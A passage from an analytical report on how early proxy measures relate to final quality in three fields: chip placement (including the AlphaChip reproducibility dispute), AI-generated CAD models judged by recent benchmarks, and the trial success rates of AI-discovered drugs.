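| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
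| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

Five of the six placers reduced the early estimate, some by a third, but all six ended with a larger worst negative slack than OpenROAD's placer. MaskPlace had by far the worst early estimate, yet it came closest to OpenROAD on worst slack and did slightly better on total slack. The final results are mixed. Only eight of the 20 circuits contain macros, so small differences between placers mean little.

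Wang and colleagues also found that HPWL between macros, the measure available earliest, correlated only weakly with the final wire length. HPWL over all pins, available once the cells are in place, predicted the final length very well, but that length correlated only weakly with slack. A team could therefore find that its all-pin HPWL estimates closely matched the routed wire length and still learn little about the chip's speed.

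An Ariane processor core with 132 macros is an extreme case. AutoDMP's layout had the least routed wire of the seven but the worst timing. MaskPlace's layout used 38 per cent more wire, the most of any, and had the best timing, with a total negative slack nearly eight times smaller than AutoDMP's. AutoDMP's layout did have the smallest area, and it used about 6 per cent less power than MaskPlace's. Wang and colleagues explain that the tools added fewer buffers to AutoDMP's layout when repairing the timing, which saved area and power but left the critical paths slow.

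### How far a layout must go before its score is useful

Reviewers benefit from knowing how much more of the flow to run before trusting a score. Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, measured this on ten ChiPBench circuits. They made 20 layouts of each circuit by changing the settings of OpenROAD's hierarchical macro placer, ran all 200 through the complete flow and recorded the timing at each stage. They calculated the rank correlation between each early measure and the final worst negative slack. This correlation measures predictive validity, using the result at the end of the software flow as a proxy for the outcome.

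| Measure | Average rank correlation with final timing | Range over the ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the reference) | | 3.7 |

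Timing measured before the clock tree is built predicted the final timing hardly better than wirelength did, even though both timing figures are slack in picoseconds. At that stage, the tools can only estimate when the clock will reach each storage element and which way the wires will run. Building the clock tree determines the clock arrival times. Global routing largely determines the wire paths, because it divides the chip into coarse tiles and chooses which tiles each connection will cross, including any detours. Detailed routing then draws the exact tracks, which takes most of the 3.7 hours and changes the ranking fairly little.

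The extra stages are well worth the computing time. In 37 hours, a team could take ten layouts through the full flow, and by the best-of-n formula the best would be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. If the team instead scored 185 layouts after global routing and chose the top one, it could expect a layout about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. Scoring the 185 by HPWL would take less than two hours, but the top layout would probably be no better than one picked at random.

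A correlation from only 20 layouts is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way, so the figures for single circuits are imprecise. The average for HPWL is more reliable, and it is close to zero. But all these layouts came from one competent placer working on the same circuit. HPWL would surely distinguish a sensible layout from a random scatter of blocks, which could need several times as much wire. It could not rank layouts that were all reasonable, as the drafts a person chooses between usually are.

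Chen and Han acknowledge that they have not repeated the comparison with layouts from another placer. All the circuits used one cell library, for an old 45-nanometre process, and the study covers only timing, because power barely varied between layouts and area was fixed. The larger limitation is that the reference timings are themselves calculated, since nobody manufactured the 200 layouts. The timings after global and detailed routing both depend on OpenROAD's models of wires and transistors, so they can share errors, like the two bracket simulations in the earlier example. The 0.86 is therefore a correlation with calculated timings, and the correlation with measured silicon is unknown for these designs.

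### A placer trained on a better measure

Chen and Han used this result to build a placer, also called PPAPlace. They generated 500 layouts for each of ten training circuits with DREAMPlace, calculated the timing of all 5,000 after global routing, and trained a neural network to predict that timing from the positions of the macros and cells. Preparing the data took about 63 hours with 16 parallel processes. Getting the timing from the full flow, at 3.7 hours per layout, would have taken the same 16 processes about 48 days.

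DREAMPlace normally optimises for short wires and an even spread of cells. PPAPlace adds the network's predicted timing as a third goal, then moves the macros slightly in the direction that improves the prediction. On five circuits kept out of training, this reduced worst negative slack by 22 per cent and total negative slack by 51 per cent on average, compared with OpenROAD's hierarchical placer, while power stayed within 2 per cent. These results were measured at the end of the full flow, not predicted by the network. Used alone, DREAMPlace had the lowest HPWL of the earlier methods in the comparison, but its worst negative slack was 61 per cent larger than the baseline's.

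Much of the improvement seems to come from the choice of training data. Chen and Han trained the same network design on timing data from different points in the flow. It ranked about 57 per cent of pairs of layouts correctly when trained on timing from before the clock tree was built, about 66 per cent with timing from after global routing, and 67 per cent with timing from the full flow.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar designs. Total negative slack fell by 59 per cent on the three test circuits related to training circuits, and by 38 per cent on the other two, both Ariane processors. On one circuit, macro adjustments guided by the network improved the true timing for about 20 rounds and then made it worse, because the layout no longer resembled anything in the training data. PPAPlace narrows the gap between proxy and final timing, but its users still need to run the later stages on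 the layout it produces.

### The AlphaChip dispute

The best-known AI placer is Google's AlphaChip. Google's researchers introduced the method in *Nature* in 2021, and reported that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The system places one macro at a time on a grid. After the last one, another program positions clusters of cells, and the software calculates a *proxy cost*:

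proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the layout packs its cells, and congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be. Some versions give density a weight of 1. The reward is the negative of this cost, so it does not measure timing directly.

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego reported at a chip-design conference that they could not reproduce the advantage Google claimed. In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined their results with an unpublished internal Google study and concluded that the method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov also objected that the *Nature* paper withheld most of the inputs needed to check it. A later version of Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*,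 appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024.

AlphaChip's developers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied the same month in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the San Diego team had left out pre-training, in which the system first practises on other designs. They compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. They added that the team had used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience for the system, had stopped training too soon and had tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, whereas Google works at 7 nanometres and below. They also reported that a Google committee had found that the internal study's data did not support its conclusions.

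Nearly everyone involved has a stake. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention. They point out that Markov did not disclose that he co-wrote the internal study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the placers Google claimed to have beaten.

To answer the objections, the San Diego team repeated its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The work was first posted in 2023, and an IEEE journal accepted this version in December 2025. The team started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, used about ten times as many experience-gathering processes as before, doubled the training and added 7-nanometre designs. Across nine cases (three designs in three manufacturing technologies), simulated annealing produced layouts with less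 wire than AlphaChip's in seven and a lower proxy cost in six. On the larger designs, human experts' layouts beat AlphaChip's on the final measures in five of six cases. AlphaChip also used far more computing, with about 21,500 processor-hours on one design against about 900 for simulated annealing.

In these tests, the proxy cost also showed how poorly it can rank layouts. AlphaChip finished with less total negative slack than simulated annealing in more than half of the nine cases, even though its proxy cost was usually higher. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor, the proxy cost ranked the layouts nearly in reverse. The table lists the layouts for the 45-nanometre version, starting with the lowest proxy cost.

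| BlackParrot layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Worst negative slack (picoseconds) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | −230 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 33.2 | −230 | −1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.02 | 23.1 | −144 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.06 | 47.8 | −205 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.15 | 26.9 | −191 | −868 |
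| Human expert | 1.26 | 25.9 | −97 | −322 |

The human expert's layout had the highest proxy cost and the best timing. Its wires were short, and its high proxy cost came from the density and congestion terms. The crowding may have been harmless, since in the 7-nanometre versions of the large designs, the router completed the human layouts about as cleanly as AlphaChip's, even though the human layouts had worse congestion scores. The two layouts with the least wire also had the best timing here. This does not contradict Chen and Han's near-zero correlation, because one BlackParrot layout used twice as much wire as another, a much wider spread than a single competent placer would probably produce.

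Cheng and colleagues measured the correlation more directly with 30 AlphaChip layouts of one Ariane design. The proxy cost ranked about 70 per cent of pairs correctly by final wirelength and 66 per cent by power, but only 55 per cent by total negative slack and 53 per cent by worst negative slack. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. They conclude that optimising this cost is unsound, but 30 layouts of one design don't settle the matter. In a separate check on random variation, they trained AlphaChip nine times on the same design, and the proxy cost ranked about 86 per cent of pairs of those layouts correctly by total negative slack. Nine layouts are also a very small sample, but the true figure for total negative slack on this design could be well above 55 per cent.

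Goldie and colleagues accept that the correlation is weak, but they don't think it matters much. They responded that the earlier version of this analysis covered a single 45-nanometre design and left out layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9, which could hide part of the relationship. They also argued that machine learning often works with weak proxies. For example, language models learn by guessing the next word, which is a noisy signal of what their developers want.

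That is a reasonable argument for using the cost as a training signal, because a weak signal can teach a system something useful over many attempts if someone tests the results by a better measure. It is a poor reason to approve one layout over another by cost, and Google's engineers don't seem to have done so. In a blind trial in 2020, the engineer responsible for each of 20 blocks of Google's AI chips ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality measures, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. It produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. This is the strongest evidence in AlphaChip's favour, but outsiders can't examine it because the blocks are confidential and the vendors' licences forbid published comparisons.

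Google has also used the layouts in production. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, which are successive Google AI chips, and 7 in the Axion processor. They recall that winning the chip team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measures. Those engineers answer for a multi-billion-dollar product, so their decision to use the layouts is evidence that the layouts were good enough to build. It can't show that they were better than the alternatives, because each chip was built with only one layout per block.

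*Nature* began investigating the paper in 2023 and published an addendum in September 2024, which Goldie and colleagues regard as full vindication. They also report that a second team at Google reproduced the results. But Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results and did not get them. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders, and in August 2026 Chen and Han still described AlphaChip's reproducibility as debated. AlphaChip may well do better on Google's recent chips, with Google's training data, than on any public design. Only Google can test that, so the dispute is unlikely to end unless Google releases a modern design along with the results.

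### Approval at tape-out

By tape-out, a layout has been through detailed routing and sign-off, and its scores are as good as they will get before manufacture, but many chips still need another version. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of respondents working on custom chips had first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was fit for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4 per cent, which Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described as the lowest in two decades.

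Siemens runs the survey every two years with Wilson Research Group. The 2026 edition had 604 participants, according to the summary in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Of these, 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so the 5 per cent is about 16 of the other 320. Chance alone could move the figure by two or three percentage points, far less than the fall since 2024. But the respondents are individuals, not a random sample of chips, and an unusually large share work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

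Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Harry Foster, Siemens's chief scientist for verification, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the rate had historically been around 30 per cent, then fell to 24 and later to 14 per cent. Up to 2022, Siemens recruited participants from industry lists, including members of its own training site. Since 2024 it has used a company that supplies survey participants and screens them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent. The drop from 24 to 14 per cent may therefore be partly due to the change in participants. This problem does not affect the drop from 14.4 to 5 per cent, though more people skipped some of the questions in 2024.

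Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if chipmakers worry about these numbers, but Foster writes that the study does not establish that AI accelerators, security requirements or any other single factor lowered the success rate. He suspects that chips have become complex in a new way. The survey also can't show whether AI tools helped or hurt. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 per cent of participants report using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9 per cent describe it as broadly integrated into their work.

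A second version doesn't always mean the first was wrongly approved. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four repeat versions after the first. At those companies, a reviewer can reasonably approve a first tape-out that will probably need changes.

Better layout scores would not catch some other failures. Schirrmeister, citing the 2024 survey, attributes 70 per cent of repeat versions to design errors that followed changes in the specification. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which each block is correct, the tests are complete and the software starts up in emulation, but the product fails under real conditions because of how firmware, workloads and power management interact. Different teams may have checked those parts separately without anyone writing down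 how they should work together.

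## CAD models: looking right, meeting requirements and working

The same problem is easier to follow in mechanical parts. An engineer who approves a CAD model of a bracket usually assumes that the file opens, the holes are in the right places, the bracket will carry its load and bolt to adjoining parts, and a workshop can make it. Any of these can be true while the others are false. In 2026 several research groups measured some of these properties separately on parts designed by AI models.

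### What a picture leaves out

An editable CAD model is a program whose parameters, such as dimensions, determine the solid it produces. Suppose a plate is 80 mm long with a hole in the middle. One program puts the hole 40 mm from the left edge, and another puts it at half the plate's length. Both produce the same plate, so a picture of it can't show which program was used. If someone lengthens the plate to 100 mm, the first program leaves the hole 10 mm off centre. That is right if the hole has to meet a bolt 40 mm from the left edge, but wrong if it has to stay central.

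Pictures can also hide faults in the solid itself. One view leaves out the back of the part, and even a full set of outside views can miss a blocked internal passage. If a 400 mm assembly fills the width of a 1,000-pixel picture, each pixel covers 0.4 mm, so a 0.2 mm gap between two pieces that should touch may not show. In *Text2CAD-Bench*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had an AI model score some designs from eight outside views. They acknowledged that these views give limited evidence of internal structure, exact dimensions or relations between parts, so they used only single solid objects for that test.

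Software can avoid some of these limits by measuring the solid directly. A geometry engine stores the solid as a *boundary representation*, a list of faces, edges and corners with a record of how they join. A program can use this to count holes, measure their diameters or check whether the surface is closed. The table lists the properties that tend to get lumped together in a single approval.

| Property | Typical automatic check | A fault that can pass it |
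|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Run it and export a file | The part is the wrong shape |
| The solid is valid | Look for open or self-crossing surfaces | The mounting holes are missing |
| It meets stated requirements | Measure dimensions and count features | There is no room for a spanner, and the brief didn't ask for any |
| It behaves when a dimension changes | Rebuild it at several values | A dimension that nobody varied has the wrong effect |
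| It carries load | Run a finite element analysis | The load in the brief is too low |
| It fits its assembly | Measure gaps and overlaps | The part fits in place but can't be slid into position |
| It can be made | Measure wall thickness and hole depth | The cutting tool can't reach a pocket |

### CADEngBench, layer by layer

*CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, August 2026) is the most complete attempt to test these properties separately. It gave eight AI models written briefs and pictures for 300 parts. For each part, the AI model wrote a Python program to build it. In a separate task, the AI model made one requested change to an existing CAD model. The AI models had one attempt at each task and could not correct a failed program.

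| Check | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and produces a valid solid | 13.3% | 58.0% |
| Also meets every measurable requirement | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Behaves correctly when one dimension changes | 6.3% | 41.4% |
| Makes the requested edit to an existing model | 59.3% | 72.3% |
| Matches the reference part in simulation | 27.0% | 46.3% |

The simulation row covers only cases where the software had a comparable pair of parts.

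Of the 2,400 generated programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid. Only 432 of those solids met all the requirements that the software could measure, so a reviewer who approved every valid solid would have been wrong in 58.1 per cent of cases.

The requirements covered the number of solids, the overall dimensions, and the size and position of round holes. Singh and colleagues added three general manufacturing limits where relevant: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. They didn't score anything the software couldn't measure. One brief is for a key, the small bar that locks a wheel to a shaft, and includes an instruction to preserve its torque capacity. None of the requirement checks measures torque, so a key could pass them all and still be too weak.

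For the parameter test, the software rebuilt each part at several values of one dimension. It checked that the right feature changed and that the features meant to stay fixed did not. One part by Gemini 3 Flash had a parameter for the size of a chamfer, or bevelled edge. The part met its requirements at the default value, but when the software tried six chamfer sizes, it got exactly the same solid each time.

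Every model passed the parameter test more often than the requirements test. Many parts therefore responded correctly to changes in the tested dimension but had other faults, such as the wrong overall size or a missing hole. A part can pass a check that looks more demanding and still fail a simpler one.

The models were much better at editing an existing design. In 1,071 cases a model made the requested edit but failed the parameter test on the part it had designed itself, and the reverse happened in only 231. Success at editing varied widely with the difficulty of the edit. On parts from Autodesk's Fusion 360 collection, the models succeeded in 247 of 248 edits when the construction history added a single independent body, but in only 40 to 46 per cent when it involved joins, cuts or several bodies.

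### The flange at its smallest radius

Singh and colleagues also ran finite element analyses on 164 of the parts. They gave the generated part and a reference part the same material, supports and load, then compared how the two responded. In the tests that pulled or bent a part, the generated part's stress and movement had to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference values. Its stress also had to stay below 125 megapascals, half the level at which the assumed metal starts to deform permanently.

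The solver failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts. Another 573 failed earlier, because the software couldn't divide the part into elements or find the surfaces to hold and load. In 554 attempts the calculation finished, but the part violated a limit or didn't match the reference. About a third of attempts passed. A completed simulation therefore shows little more than the software's ability to analyse the shape, so a reviewer still has to read the result.

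One of the failures was a flange, a flat ring with bolt holes that joins two pipes, with a cone rising from it. The program's parameter for the flange's outer radius should have changed only the rim, but it also changed the base of the cone and the circle of bolt holes. This kind of error can go unnoticed until someone changes the radius. Suppose the rim has a radius of 60 mm and the bolt holes lie 45 mm from the centre. A program that fixes that distance at 45 mm and one that sets it to three-quarters of the rim radius produce the same flange. If someone reduces the rim radius to 54 mm, the second program moves the holes to 40.5 mm, and they no longer line up with those on the other pipe.

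In the real example, the simulation ran successfully at every radius. But at the smallest radius, the stress in the generated flange was 3.43 MPa, about three times the 1.15 MPa in the reference. The narrower cone presumably left less metal to carry the load.

Neither flange was close to breaking, since 3.43 MPa is less than 3 per cent of the limit, but the result shows that the program linked the wrong dimensions. The same rule would fail a part with 30 per cent less stress than the reference, even though that part might be better. The simulation row in the table therefore measures how closely a part matches the reference design, and measures strength only indirectly.

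Testing at a single size would have caught most of the disagreements. The verdict changed at sizes other than the default in only 22 of 435 matched cases (about 5 per cent). Still, a team that keeps a family of parts for years will eventually use those other sizes.

### What newer models still get wrong

The eight models date from 2025 and early 2026, and Singh and colleagues ran them with little or no extended reasoning. The resulting percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but current systems still fail in several of the same ways.

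At least one newer model almost always writes a program that runs. In *MUSE*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 106 designs, including chairs, tables and card holders, many with several parts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that ran for 99 per cent of the designs, and 90 per cent had valid geometry. Only 58 per cent passed all five of the benchmark's checks, which cover the program, the geometry, the set of components, the joints between them and the apparent function. With the older GPT-5.5, 77 per cent ran and 35 per cent passed all five checks. Some of the improvement may come from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which GPT-6 Astra used and the other models did not.

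Making parts fit together remains difficult. The clearance between a rectangular peg and its slot is the slot's width minus the peg's, so a designer who wants 0.2 mm of clearance for a 20 mm peg needs a 20.2 mm slot. GPT-6 Astra's clearances differed from the reference by 0.33 mm on average in the cases Dong and colleagues could measure. If the clearance in this example were too small by that amount, the slot would be 0.13 mm narrower than the peg.

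The MUSE checks measure joints in their final position, not whether there is an order in which someone could put the pieces together. Nobody has manufactured or assembled the reference designs, and an AI model judges function from drawings. An earlier version of the paper had "Manufacturable, Functional, and Assemblable" in its title. The revised title describes the evidence better because it mentions only assembly structure and interface geometry.

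*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) examines GPT-6 Astra more closely. The researchers gave it tools, its highest reasoning setting and as much time as it needed, up to 3 hours 41 minutes. Working from engineering drawings, it produced parts for a milling fixture that fitted together. Every part of a bench vise was a valid solid, but some parts overlapped when assembled. A six-cylinder engine couldn't be assembled because holes for pipe connections and alignment were missing. One of the engine's bolt heads was 9 mm thick instead of 6 mm because the model had misread an upside-down numeral.

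AI-generated CAD models also still fail sometimes when their dimensions change. Zou and colleagues asked the AI model to rebuild 11 existing parts and assemblies as editable CAD models. Only six were valid solids, and the team made ten changes to each of these. The six CAD models handled 52 of the 60 changes correctly. In one failure, making a housing deeper added material that covered its holes. Four of the 11 CAD models passed all ten changes.

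These samples are small, mostly with one run per case, and chance clearly affects the results. For example, GPT-6 Astra left holes out of a simple bracket when it had the full drawing, but included them when the researchers removed most of the dimensions.

Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), of gNucleus AI, compared 13 combinations of model and agent on 100 tasks in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*. The results date from September. Each task's score combines the part's similarity to a reference with a score for its dimensions, and is zero if either is zero, so a system's average score is not the percentage of tasks it completed. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 85 per cent on rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, up from 63 per cent for Opus 5. On tasks that required a part and then an edited version of it, the gain was smaller, from 37 to 40 per cent, and the best system,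 GPT-6 Astra in Codex, averaged 44 per cent. All 13 systems scored zero on five of these tasks.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a zero for either version makes the score for the whole task zero. The benchmark also can't show whether a system edited its first model or built the second from scratch. Even so, systems seem to have improved much faster at copying a finished shape from a drawing than at producing a correct design and a correct revision.

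### Tests that run on the solid

In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) test CAD models the way programmers test code. Each test is a short Python program that examines the solid and returns pass or fail. For a disk with four holes, one test might count the solids and another might check for five cylindrical faces, one around the rim and one in each hole. A design passes only if it passes every test. In one of their examples, the holes were so close to the rim that they broke through it and became open slots. The tests caught this by checking for enclosed holes.

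An AI model writes the tests from the written request without seeing the reference design. The software then runs them on the reference, which should pass, and on deliberately faulty versions, or *mutants*, which should each fail at least one test. A mutant might have an off-centre hole or a missing leg. When a mutant passes every test, the AI model receives a description of the fault and revises the tests, for up to four rounds. Mallis and colleagues built 5,937 tests this way for 200 designs, each with a short and a detailed request.

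They then tried the revised tests on new mutants that hadn't been used in the revisions. The tests caught 73 per cent of the faults for the short requests and 79 per cent for the detailed ones, up from 55 and 64 per cent before revision. The real figures could be lower, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the tests and generated the new faults, and may have left out the same kinds of mistake each time.

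The test scores matched expert judgement better than simple shape comparison did. Five experts judged 125 generated designs, and the researchers used the majority verdict. Given one design the experts accepted and one they rejected, the test score ranks the accepted one higher about 85 per cent of the time. Chamfer distance, a common measure of how far apart two surfaces lie, does so about 67 per cent of the time. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, so no method could match them all.

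Tests can also help during design. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and ran its own tests and printed measurements of the unfinished part as it worked, the share of its designs that passed the benchmark's separate tests rose from 72 to 81 per cent on short requests and from 58 to 63 per cent on detailed ones.

### Could enough checks replace human approval?

There is a good case for relying heavily on automatic checks. They can measure a 0.3 mm error that a person would miss on screen, and they apply the same standard to the thousandth draft as to the first. Each time someone finds a new kind of fault, a programmer can write a test for it. If this continued long enough, people might have nothing left to approve.

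Tests can miss faults. Suppose a set of tests passes every good draft and catches 79 per cent of the faulty ones. If half the drafts are faulty, 17 per cent of those that pass will be faulty too, and if four in five are faulty, 46 per cent will be. Adding tests would lower these shares, mainly if the new tests cover different faults.

Stricter checks can also reject good designs, especially when they compare a draft with a reference. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Claude Fable 5.1 designed a clevis, a forked connector, that passed all 44 dimension checks but scored only 0.27 out of 1 for similarity to the reference. The low score may reflect a mistake in a dimension that the checks didn't cover. But a design gets no credit for volume if its volume is off by just 1 per cent, and the score also depends on how the program divides the surface into faces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other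 valid constructions can score badly in such comparisons. A reviewer can't tell from the score alone whether the clevis would work.

Joints have the same problem. Two parts fixed rigidly together often have several flat faces where they could meet, and Singh and colleagues note that a model can choose a plausible pair of faces that differs from the recorded one.

Looser comparisons miss real errors. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on industrial parts and rescaled each result before measuring its overlap with the reference, so a bracket of the right shape but half the right size would get full marks for overlap. The choice of measure also affected which model came first. GPT-5.5's programs ran most often, 93 per cent of the time, but the surfaces they produced overlapped the reference by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi K3 had the best overlap, but its programs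 ran only 34 per cent of the time.

Tests based on the request avoid the need for a single correct shape, but they can contain assumptions. Mallis and colleagues show a test for a four-legged table that requires exactly 18 faces. That is correct if the legs are flush with the corners of the tabletop. If the designer moves each leg in by a few millimetres, the table has 26 faces and fails, though most customers would accept it. Someone then has to decide whether the table or the test is at fault.

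The faults that are hardest to catch with automated tests are those that break a requirement nobody wrote down. When Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 12 written requests, all 12 designs met every listed requirement, and 11 were valid solids. Yet the researchers found gaps where parts should have joined, drive components connected to nothing and pieces that served no purpose. An engineer wouldn't think to specify that a drive shaft must be attached to something. A programmer could now write a test for that fault, but a person first had to find it by looking at designs that had already passed.

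Physical checks also depend on human judgement. The source files for CADEngBench didn't include verified operating conditions, so Singh and colleagues chose the materials and loads themselves, which they say don't represent the parts' real use. In industry, too, someone has to decide how hard a bracket will be pulled, how often, and for how many years.

Automatic checks can therefore take over much of the routine measuring, leaving people more time to judge whether the list of requirements is complete and the loads are realistic. How much further a team can rely on the checks depends on how much harm a mistake could do. None of these studies reports manufacturing the AI-designed parts and testing them in use, so they don't show how well passing every check predicts that a part will work. This hardly matters for a plastic cable clip, which anyone can print for pennies and try. A lifting bracket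 could injure someone if it failed, so it needs an engineer's approval and a physical load test before use.

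## Drug discovery: passing the next stage and passing the last

Drug developers run human trials of the candidates they approve, so researchers can compare success at the next stage with success at the final one. The CAD studies lack this evidence. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* reports that about 52 per cent of drugs that enter Phase I pass it and 28.9 per cent of those in Phase II pass that, but only about 8 per cent of the drugs that start human trials reach the market.

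### What each gate measures

Chemists start by measuring how tightly a compound binds to its target, usually with purified protein or cells in a dish, and whether it also binds to proteins it shouldn't affect. They then estimate how well the gut will absorb it, how quickly the liver will break it down and whether it harms cells. A compound can bind tightly and still fail because too little of it reaches the target.

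In animal studies, toxicologists look for organ damage at high doses, and pharmacologists check whether the drug helps animals with an artificial version of the disease. To test a drug for lung scarring, pharmacologists commonly injure a mouse's lungs with a chemical and treat the scars that form over the next few weeks. Those scars partly heal by themselves, whereas the human disease develops over years and does not heal.

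Phase I trials also show how long the drug stays in people's blood. But until Phase II, most of the evidence is about the molecule, and the evidence for the choice of target is indirect.

That choice can be wrong in several ways. Researchers may pick a protein because diseased tissue contains a lot of it, even though the disease caused the excess. Or the protein may help start the disease but no longer matter once patients have symptoms. Verubecestat, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, did extremely well on most early measures. It blocked an enzyme that brain cells need to make amyloid-beta, the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (Egan et al., 2018) reported that the drug cut amyloid-beta in spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent. Yet after a year and a half, patients who took it had declined as much as those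 on placebo.

All the molecules in a programme usually share one target, so a wrong target lowers every candidate's chances. Generating another thousand molecules and choosing the tightest binder does not fix that.

### The record of AI-discovered drugs

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues, who included consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published the first systematic count of how AI-discovered drugs fared in trials. They reported success rates of 80 to 90 per cent in Phase I and about 40 per cent in Phase II. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts as 21 of 24 drugs in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II.

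Chance probably doesn't explain the Phase I result. If the true rate were 65 per cent, near the top of most historical estimates, 21 or more successes in 24 would happen only about once in 75 tries. The Phase II result is much less informative, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes the data firm PitchBook, which notes that 40 per cent is still better than the industry's 29 per cent, but drugs with a true success rate of 29 per cent would have four or more successes in about a third of samples of ten.

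More recent figures come from the health-data company IQVIA. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for programmes without AI at similar companies. In Phase II the two groups had similar success rates, and too few programmes had finished Phase III to analyse. IQVIA checked that each programme used AI, which makes the comparison more trustworthy but keeps the sample small.

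The comparison with similar companies matters because published averages for Phase I vary widely. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites a figure from the FDA, the American regulator, that about 70 per cent of drugs move on from Phase I. A rate of 75 per cent would be only slightly better than that average.

A drug that does well in one phase may still not advance to the next. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, but its developers dropped it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Companies also drop drugs because a competitor is ahead or money is short, so the share of drugs that advance reflects business decisions as well as the quality of the molecules.

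If AI raises only the Phase I success rate, the benefit is limited. If that rate rose from 52 to 75 per cent and the later rates stayed the same, the share of drugs that go from Phase I to the market would rise from 8.1 to 11.7 per cent. Santoro (2026), a critic of how investors have valued the field, puts the average trial at about $4 million in Phase I and $13 million in Phase II. At those prices, spending on trials for each drug that reaches Phase III would fall from about $72 million to $63 million. The same proportional improvement in Phase II success would instead reduce it to $50 million, because companies would run fewer Phase II trials for each drug that reaches Phase III.

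### Better molecules or better targets?

Many researchers conclude that AI has improved molecules more than the choice of target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that Phase I mainly tests the molecule's properties, while Phase II tests the biological idea behind it, so the fall to ordinary success rates in Phase II suggests that AI has not yet made that idea more likely to be right. PitchBook suggests instead that better target selection may explain the Phase I results. That is possible because blocking the wrong protein can itself be dangerous, but a short trial in healthy people can't show that a target drives a disease.

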